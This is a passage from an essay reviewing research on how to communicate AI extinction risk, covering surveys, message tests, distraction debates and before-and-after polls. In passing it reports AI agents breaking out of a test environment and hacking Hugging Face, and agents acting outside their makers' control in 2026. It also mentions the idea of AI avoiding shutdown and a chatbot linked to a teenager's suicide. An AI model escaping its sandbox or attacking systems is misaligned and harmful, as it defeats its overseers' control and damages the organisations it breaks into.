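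One reason to start from concerns people already have is that people avoid reminders of death. This idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people would find the knowledge of their own death unbearable without defences against it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes the most direct defences, which people use when they are consciously thinking about death, such as switching off the news or telling themselves that they aren't at risk. The theory also predicts that people will hold more tightly to their culture's beliefs, which give them a sense that something will outlast them. Trippenbach and colleagues expect both reactions to a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They think it gets people's attention, but that most people then dismiss it and cling to what they already believed.

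The idea that thinking about death makes people cling to their beliefs has held up badly in large studies. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes how 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 people. Some participants reflected on their own death, while a control group thought about something harmless. Everyone then rated two essay writers, one for the United States and one against it. In the original experiment, thinking about death made Americans favour the pro-American writer more strongly. Roughly half of the new laboratories followed detailed advice from the original researchers and the rest worked from the published method, but neither group found the effect.

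*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports an overall difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Defenders of the theory, including one of the original experimenters, found a significant effect when they counted only laboratories with at least 40 people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 sets of inclusion rules, and most of the results were evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* report smaller attempts that also failed. Klein and colleagues caution that the effect might still appear in some political climates.

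Another part of the theory did replicate. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain, then form words from scattered letters or complete words with missing letters. Those who had written about death came up with more words such as "coffin" and "skull". So a warning about extinction probably puts death in people's minds. But none of these studies measured whether people turn away from the message, which is what a campaigner most needs to know. People may well turn away, but the psychology behind this barrier is much less settled than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest.

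Their second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, and ends up owing more than 18 quintillion grains. AI that helps to build better AI might speed up in a similar way, so people who expect progress at a steady rate will find a scenario such as *AI 2027* unrealistic. This could explain why many people expect the danger to be far off. However, a speaker can make the case for extinction risk without mentioning growth, because a very powerful machine whose goals nobody can check is a problem whether it arrives suddenly or after decades of steady progress.

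The third barrier is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information more when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest comparison most people have is a film like *The Terminator*, which makes the danger look like fiction.

Nuclear war is difficult for this theory to explain. Few people in 1983 had experienced a nuclear attack, yet that year's film *The Day After* influenced public opinion about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of them remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that the barrier gets lower once people have something real to compare the danger with. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, after the paper came out, gave people an example of machines acting outside their makers'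 control.

The paper also reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing at the same time. According to the paper, search volumes are volatile and may not predict lasting involvement. The pattern also seems to conflict with the idea that people avoid reminders of death, since the AI story they looked up most was about teenagers who had died. Perhaps people avoid thinking about only their own deaths, or perhaps a story about a particular person holds their attention in a way that a forecast doesn't.

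### What people in five countries worried about

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried about their children befriending an AI, and 69% about their children having a romantic relationship with one. Only 31% of respondents felt confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

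Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as for jobs and relationships. So the figures above don't show that people worry less about losing control. Trippenbach and colleagues complain that this concern has stayed flat, that most people think a catastrophe is unlikely, and that no movement has come of it. But AI's low ranking also counts against starting from concerns people already have, because newspapers had been running stories about AI and jobs for years by then without making AI a leading issue.

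The survey also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilize. Respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 questions, and a statistical program sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. The authors recommend two of these groups:

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, who use AI a lot, often have mid-level office jobs and fear for them, and join protests more often than average
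- "World Guardians", about 31 million, who are older and richer, vote, sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs

Fifty-seven percent of the World Guardians, the larger of the two groups, worry about AI making decisions in warfare. This group already thinks about dangers to the world, so a campaigner who assumed that people respond only to personal threats would misjudge it.

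### Testing 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the authors tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk covers extinction and comparably permanent disasters. To compare the messages they used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which works like this:

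1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. They pick the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to.
3. They do this 15 times with different sets of four.
4. The researchers work out from everyone's choices how strongly each message did compared with the others.

In total there were 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 places to fill, so each message appeared about 3,540 times, or a little more than three times per person. A simple way to score a message is:

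score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

The table shows this with invented counts.

| Message about | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,400 | 500 | +0.25 |
| Mental health | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Existential risk | 500 | 1,300 | −0.23 |

When people rate messages out of ten, some give everything an eight and others never go above five. MaxDiff avoids this problem by having everyone choose one best and one worst message. It also spares them from ranking all 18 messages at once, which would be tiring.

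In the test, messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to choose messages on the other three themes as worst, and existential risk had the lowest average. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

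But the scores are relative, so they can't support a conclusion that strong. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero, and some would be negative even if all the messages were excellent. Suppose a jobs message would persuade 40 people in 100 to sign a petition, and an extinction message 35. The scores could look much the same if the figures were 4 and 0 instead. In the first case a campaign could use either message, while in the second the extinction message would be useless.

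Like the averages in the research on advice, these averages can also hide disagreement. A message chosen 1,500 times as best and 1,500 times as worst would score zero, and so would one that hardly anyone chose as either.

With 3,540 appearances per message, chance alone would shift a score by only a few hundredths. The small number of messages per theme is a bigger problem. One of the three on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three differently worded messages about extinction might also have done better or worse. The researchers argue that the theme mattered more than the wording, because messages about jobs and children did well in every style they tried.

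The study also didn't measure what people believed or did after reading a message. Respondents guessed which message would make them act, and people are often wrong about that. In the study's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore score highest and still lead worried people to sign up for a course instead of writing to their representative. The messages about children don't have this weakness, and their scores also varied the least.

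### From jobs to extinction

Even if worries about jobs and children do mobilize people, the argument works only if that mobilization bears on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI with the environment, where air quality, wildlife and energy security were once separate subjects with separate campaigners and gradually merged into one political cause. They call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and say that concern doesn't automatically spread from one issue to the next.

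Their best example is suicide linked to chatbots. A government that wanted to prevent it might require:

- safety tests before a company releases a model
- independent audits
- legal liability for harm
- transparency, including protection for whistleblowers

All of these could later help with more dangerous systems. An agency that already has the power to test what a chatbot tells a depressed teenager could also test whether a model deceives its developers.

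All four measures come from the worry about children, though, but the theme that did best was jobs. A government that wants to reassure voters about jobs can pay for retraining, raise unemployment benefits or tax automation. A tax might slow AI down a little by making it less profitable, but none of these policies requires anyone to find out what a model's goals are. The authors also warn that campaigns about children might go no further than age limits and parental controls, which could satisfy the public without giving any regulator much power.

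No study has tracked whether people who worry about jobs go on to support measures against extinction, so the size of the spillover is unknown. PauseAI failed to interest artists who were angry about AI, which suggests that the spillover can be close to zero. A jobs campaign that was five times as likely as an extinction campaign to start a movement would still be the worse choice for someone worried about extinction if its movement were less than a fifth as likely to win laws that reduce that risk.

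Whether to start from people's existing concerns probably depends on which laws a campaigner wants. A commenter on the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that a halt to AI development would also deal with many of the nearer problems, or at least allow more time to solve them. Someone who wants a halt can therefore truthfully tell a worried office worker that they want the same thing. But the commenter thinks people who regard job losses or bias as the real problem will look for a fix to that problem and be content to let companies continue developing AI once they have it. Those fixes might even draw money and talented people away from alignment.

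*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage done by present AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a misaligned superintelligence. For example, a country whose people can't agree on what is true might respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. The paper describes itself as a first step and doesn't estimate how large the effect is. But a speaker who accepts the argument can treat misinformation and catastrophe as one subject.

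### When it becomes a bait and switch

Critics could fairly call some versions of this approach a bait and switch, for example if a campaigner recruits parents by talking about chatbots and then uses their signatures to lobby for limits on superintelligence. Soares objects to substituting milder topics because they don't match what the speaker believes. A second problem is that the parents may not get what they signed up for.

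If the campaign wins independent audits that make chatbots safer for children, the parents have lost nothing, even if the organizers mostly wanted the audits for another reason. Coalitions often work this way. But if the organizers agree to drop the rules on chatbots in exchange for a rule on the largest models, they have used the parents' support to get something the parents never asked for, and they could do it only because they had kept quiet about their priorities.

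Trippenbach and colleagues state their aims in a publicly available paper, but few of the parents will read it. They recommend presenting each nearer harm as evidence that AI needs systematic regulation. They don't say whether or when the campaigner should mention extinction to the people who join. The simplest protection is to mention it early and briefly: "I started working on this because I think AI could eventually kill people on a huge scale, but I'm here tonight about the chatbots in your children's phones." Nobody seems to have tested how much support a campaigner would lose by saying this.

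### The opposite worry: that extinction crowds out everything else

Many people who work on present harms think that talk of extinction takes attention from problems AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also considered fears for human existence exaggerated. It didn't rule out a catastrophe, but it didn't want these fears to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

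Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema* magazine in 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and funders have limits too. If the world makes preventing extinction a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's statement asked, other problems must get less attention. They expect those problems to be AI's effects on workers and privacy, biased decisions, and misuse by authoritarian governments.

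They also give an example of rules that conflict. To stop a dangerous AI from spreading, a government might limit the open release of models and training data. Because those limits could make it harder to see how AI systems work and could help the largest companies keep their monopolies, a regulator would have to choose which risk to prioritize.

Richards and colleagues compare the concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so an argument of this form would put extinction first however unlikely it was. They note that people don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could destroy humanity, but governments spend relatively little on deflecting one because an impact probably won't happen soon.

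This is a good objection to giving extinction infinite weight, but it is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 10%. The essay's disagreement with that person is mainly about probability. It argues that a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, partly because AI will long depend on people to run power stations and make chips. A reader who accepts this should also agree that extinction is a distraction, but someone who thinks 10% is about right could use the same premise about finite attention to conclude that deepfakes are the distraction.

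The authors claim that giving priority to extinction may harm work on known problems, while "the converse is not true". They expect work on known problems, such as AI that manipulates people, to help prevent extinction as well. Some of it may, but if attention is as limited as they say, hearings on chatbots also draw attention away from loss of control.

### Is the warning a form of advertising?

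Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that most of the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement are genuinely worried, and that some are his friends. But he suspects that talk of extinction benefits AI companies in two ways.

Calo argues that addressing a distant threat costs little. He expects work on extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, whereas repairing the harm that AI already does to workers, the environment and victims of bias would be expensive. He also argues that warning of extinction makes a product sound very powerful: "Doomsaying is great marketing." A business that hears the warning may worry mainly about being left behind, and a politician may conclude that the country has to build the technology before China does.

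The statement contained no specific demands on the companies whose executives signed it, so Calo's first point was reasonable at the time. But it doesn't fit campaigners' later demands, such as a ban on superintelligence, which would cost AI companies far more than removing bias from their products. It also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky, who has no AI product to sell, is the most alarmed. A company's motive for making a claim is at most a reason to give its word less weight and look for evidence from people who have nothing to gain.

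*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the complaint into premises and tests each one. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. In this reconstruction, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and leads companies to steer discussion towards the future and politicians to legislate for it.

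Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. It is therefore a little surprising for a company to advertise by saying its product might cause human extinction, though AI is unusual in that the same abilities would make it both useful and dangerous.

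Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. They also cite steady public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for groups that work on it. They conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Laws on deepfakes might have passed sooner, or there might have been fewer of them.

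### Three experiments on distraction

The best evidence on individual people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose a prediction after seeing the results.

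Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

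If extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
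| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by luck.

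The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This fits half of Calo's theory, since talk of doom made AI seem more powerful in that one respect, but the result doesn't show that anyone wanted to buy AI. For immediate harms, six of the seven differences in the table are positive. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment, where the published figures imply a 95% interval of very roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

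In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is consistent with the low score for existential risk in the MaxDiff test.

These experiments tested a few headlines on paid online volunteers, who answered immediately afterwards. They don't show the effect of months of such headlines, or of a whole book that presumes extinction. The measures in the table are ratings, so a participant could give every harm a nine. Someone deciding which bill to debate first has to choose between them, and a forced choice like MaxDiff would better reflect that decision. Hoes states the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring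 at the expense" of present ones.

Arvind Narayanan, who argued against using p(doom) in policy, once believed the distraction argument. In a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he welcomed the study and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for another reason. He distinguishes distraction in people's opinions from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks neither has happened. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other since Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they generally don't want to work together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats distraction among coalitions as an unresolved question, because an experiment on individuals can't show where funding, expertise and regulators' time go.

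Opening with jobs or children could backfire if hearing about proximate harms makes people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but the regression results they report are for the extinction headlines. According to the post that quotes Narayanan, the effect is real in Washington. Officials there reportedly came to associate the word "safety" with AI ethics campaigns, which the Trump administration disliked, and became less willing to listen to anyone warning about extinction until they had heard the argument explained. This is one writer's impression, but it points to a practical difficulty with opening on shared concerns, since not every audience has the same ones. Bias may be a good opening with some legislators and a bad one with others, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans of both parties care about children's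 safety.

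## What happens to people's views when they hear the extinction argument

Most people who hear the argument for extinction give the same estimate of the risk afterwards as before. Those who change their estimate usually raise it, although in one small poll that presented objections with the argument, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. These findings come from a handful of mostly small studies, and people who want the public to worry about AI ran several of them.

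### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares ran the same anonymous poll before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both.

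On average, these 89 people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds like a much bigger change. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. With 89 respondents, the median is the 45th answer in order of size. Suppose 44 of them had chosen 60% or more before the talk. If one more person moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median would jump by 20 points, but the mean would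 rise by only 20 / 89, or about 0.2 points. More than one person moved at Harvard, but the mean is still the better guide to how far the audience moved.

The ranges may also have raised the estimates, since four of the seven started at 40% or higher. The instruction to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded" may have raised them too.

People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

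| Had heard of the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all, and must have moved up to bring the total to 29.

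Only two self-described experts changed their estimates, and both lowered them. If people who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, two people would both go down a quarter of the time. All nine newcomers who changed their estimates raised them, which would happen only once in 512 times, so their movement is very unlikely to be chance. The two groups had started with similar estimates. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone shaken by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little.

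The study had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, so some of the rise may come from social pressure or just from spending an hour thinking about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend an event about human extinction from AI, so we can infer little about the general public from the results. Forty people answered only the first poll, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. The researchers weren't neutral, since Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk about his own book.

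The average listener moved modestly toward Soares's view. If his own estimate is around 95%, they closed 6.4 of the 44.5 percentage points between them. Researchers who study advice call this share the weight given to the adviser's view. Here it was about 0.14, roughly half the average in such studies. Among listeners who had heard only a little about the subject before, it was about 0.27.

The event also combined the two framings. The book's title presumes that superintelligence would be fatal, while Kestin treated this as debatable in the conversation. A third poll right after Soares's talk would have shown whether the objections moved people back toward their earlier views.

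Listeners also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and those who had heard only a little before gained 0.8. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they read as a sign of belief updating. It could be, but a skilled speaker can also make people feel they understand something when they don't. The poll had no questions asking people to explain the argument or name its weakest step.

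### Articles and videos in 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, ran the earliest of these before-and-after studies. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about the same increase in percentage points as at Harvard, but from a much lower starting point.

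Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. On average, 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. But the Observatory counted every rise as a success and every fall as no effect, so careless answers would have inflated the result. If 10% of people had moved AI up the list at random and another 10% had moved it down, the Observatory would have reported increased awareness in 10%. One reader pointed out a similar problem with the percentage question. There was no control group here either, and people who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone are likely to have AI in mind when asked again what might cause extinction.

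In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item.

| Item | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | About 8 points | 1.5 |
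| Fox News video, on the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on extinction being "not inconceivable" | About 4 points | 0.9 |

These results are at best weak evidence for presumption framing. Yudkowsky's article, which presumes extinction, raised readers' estimates the most, and the article that called extinction only "not inconceivable" was among the two that raised them least. Comparing the two *TIME* articles is fairer because they appeared in the same magazine, and Yudkowsky's raised estimates by 7 points more than the other. But the two articles have different authors and arguments, and they raised concern by the same amount. With 50 readers each, the 7-point gap could also be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess, but not an extreme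 one), the margin of error on that gap would be about 8 points either way.

The Observatory attributed the differences to trust in the outlets. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *TIME*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. This explanation fits the figures for concern fairly well but the extinction estimates less well, since one *TIME* article ranked near the bottom and the Fox News video did about as well as *The Economist*.

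These results probably overstate the effect the same articles would have today. In April 2023, only about 12% of participants named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction before they read or watched anything, even though the Existential Risk Observatory counted answers such as "robots" and "computers". Many more people have heard the argument since then, and at Harvard those who already knew it well changed their views the least.

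### An argument about music

A control group shows how much of a change would have happened anyway. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace describes an informal version of this idea. She and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest of which had 500 participants. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 short arguments, and estimated it again.

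One of the 11 arguments in the poll was a placebo. Participants saw it introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to producing music. They rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments were worse than the placebo at raising people's estimates.

In the large poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. If roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so even the direction of the effect isn't certain. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking of the arguments, including the placebo's place in it, is mostly noise. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says she did no careful error checking. Still, the result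 is a reason to doubt any study that measures people's views before and after a message and attributes any rise to the argument.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often rely on it. Participants read that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%". But their own initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so 5% was reassuring for many of them. A commenter on Grace's post suspects that people first overstate their fear and then move towards the number they read. ControlAI avoids this problem when it briefs lawmakers, because the expert statement it reads to them contains no number.

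The first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, produced the most relevant result for the dispute over framing. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose slightly overall.

So a message that includes objections may alarm people much less. But the polls had different participants, who weren't randomly assigned to see objections or not. The objections also came last and without replies. A speaker who treats extinction as an open question can raise an objection and then explain why they don't find it reassuring, which a commenter on Grace's post suggests trying in future surveys. A lower estimate also doesn't mean that the discussion went badly. Someone who quickly guesses 24%, then changes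 it to 15% after hearing a good objection, may have reasoned better than someone who never heard it.

### Making the danger concrete

People may need to picture a danger before they take it seriously. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours thesis for which Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read short stories about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, and the versions about individual victims raised it slightly more.

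The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, but their account contains a contradiction. The text says readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, while the caption under one figure says they found them less vivid. The published coefficients show which is right. The analysis coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and estimated that the route through vividness had an effect of −0.04. This number is a product:

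(effect of statistics on vividness) × (effect of vividness on concern) = −0.04

The product is negative only if exactly one of the two factors is negative. If statistics made stories less vivid, then vividness increased concern, as the researchers conclude. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean that vividness reduced concern and that their advice is backwards.

The two versions differed by only 0.06 points on the concern scale. The researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so readers who felt more worried may simply have rated the story as more vivid. The most compelling story described someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only one the researchers had invented rather than based on a news report. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to describe dangers that haven't happened yet. But harm to one person is very different from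 extinction, which would leave no survivors for a story to follow.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, one in July and one in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see which sentences they liked. Engagious started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks, and finished with proposed regulations.

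In July the script supported the claim about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking out of their test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people who would have dismissed catastrophe as conjecture now found it plausible. Noah Wilson, who has tried to convince friends and family, describes similar initial skepticism. People tell him that every new technology brings predictions of disaster that don't come true.

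Engagious had expected that starting with familiar concerns would earn enough credibility to bring up catastrophe, but found that the script also needed a real example. This complicates the case for opening with shared concerns but doesn't refute it, because the groups never heard a script that opened with catastrophe. The July participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules might not need the extinction argument.

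But the evidence is weak. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or any scores. The August script also differed in other ways, for example by including an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction, and the two rounds may have drawn different kinds of people.

### Experiments that assigned people at random

Some researchers have avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning people to different messages. In an early example, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), some participants read a single sentence saying that AI could make life better, and others read one calling it a Pandora's box that "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither, so one sentence about extinction evidently has very little effect by itself. Pictures, including menacing robots from films,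 made no difference.

Full articles change people's views more than shorter messages do. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Those who read about the risks rated AI's likely effects 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than a control group that read only a definition of AI. They also rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important, while the article about benefits didn't reduce support for regulation. However, both articles dealt mostly with jobs, health care, public safety and education. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining article readers were therefore probably more attentive than the control group, which could have exaggerated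 the effect.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something similar with specialists. Most of the 111 participants were academic researchers in AI. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on why alignment is hard
- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
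- an ordinary *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction, as a control

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose a little, but the change was not statistically significant, and no text clearly did better than another. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One reader complained that their text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that theirs offered drama instead of evidence.

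This matches the result from the small group of experts at Harvard, who didn't become more worried either. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed any difference between texts that wasn't very large.

Field suspects that sceptical researchers don't know the alignment literature. Researchers who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, were less likely to call the risk overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Some of this may be because people who already worry have more reason to learn the vocabulary. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear excerpt by Russell might also have shifted views more than it did, although people can't learn much from five minutes of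 reading.

People publicly dispute whether to presume extinction or leave the question open, but none of these experiments compares the two framings. The first two compared good news about AI with bad news. Field's texts differ in author, topic, style and age. Hoes and Gilardi changed the subject of the headlines, Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes, and another team varied how fearful or hopeful the message sounded. Grace's polls come closest, but they differed in whether people saw objections, not in which side had to prove its case.

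### An experiment that would compare the framings

Such a test would not be hard to design. It needs two openings crossed with two ways of treating extinction, which makes four messages.

| | Presumes extinction | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with extinction | Message A | Message B |
| Opens with jobs | Message C | Message D |

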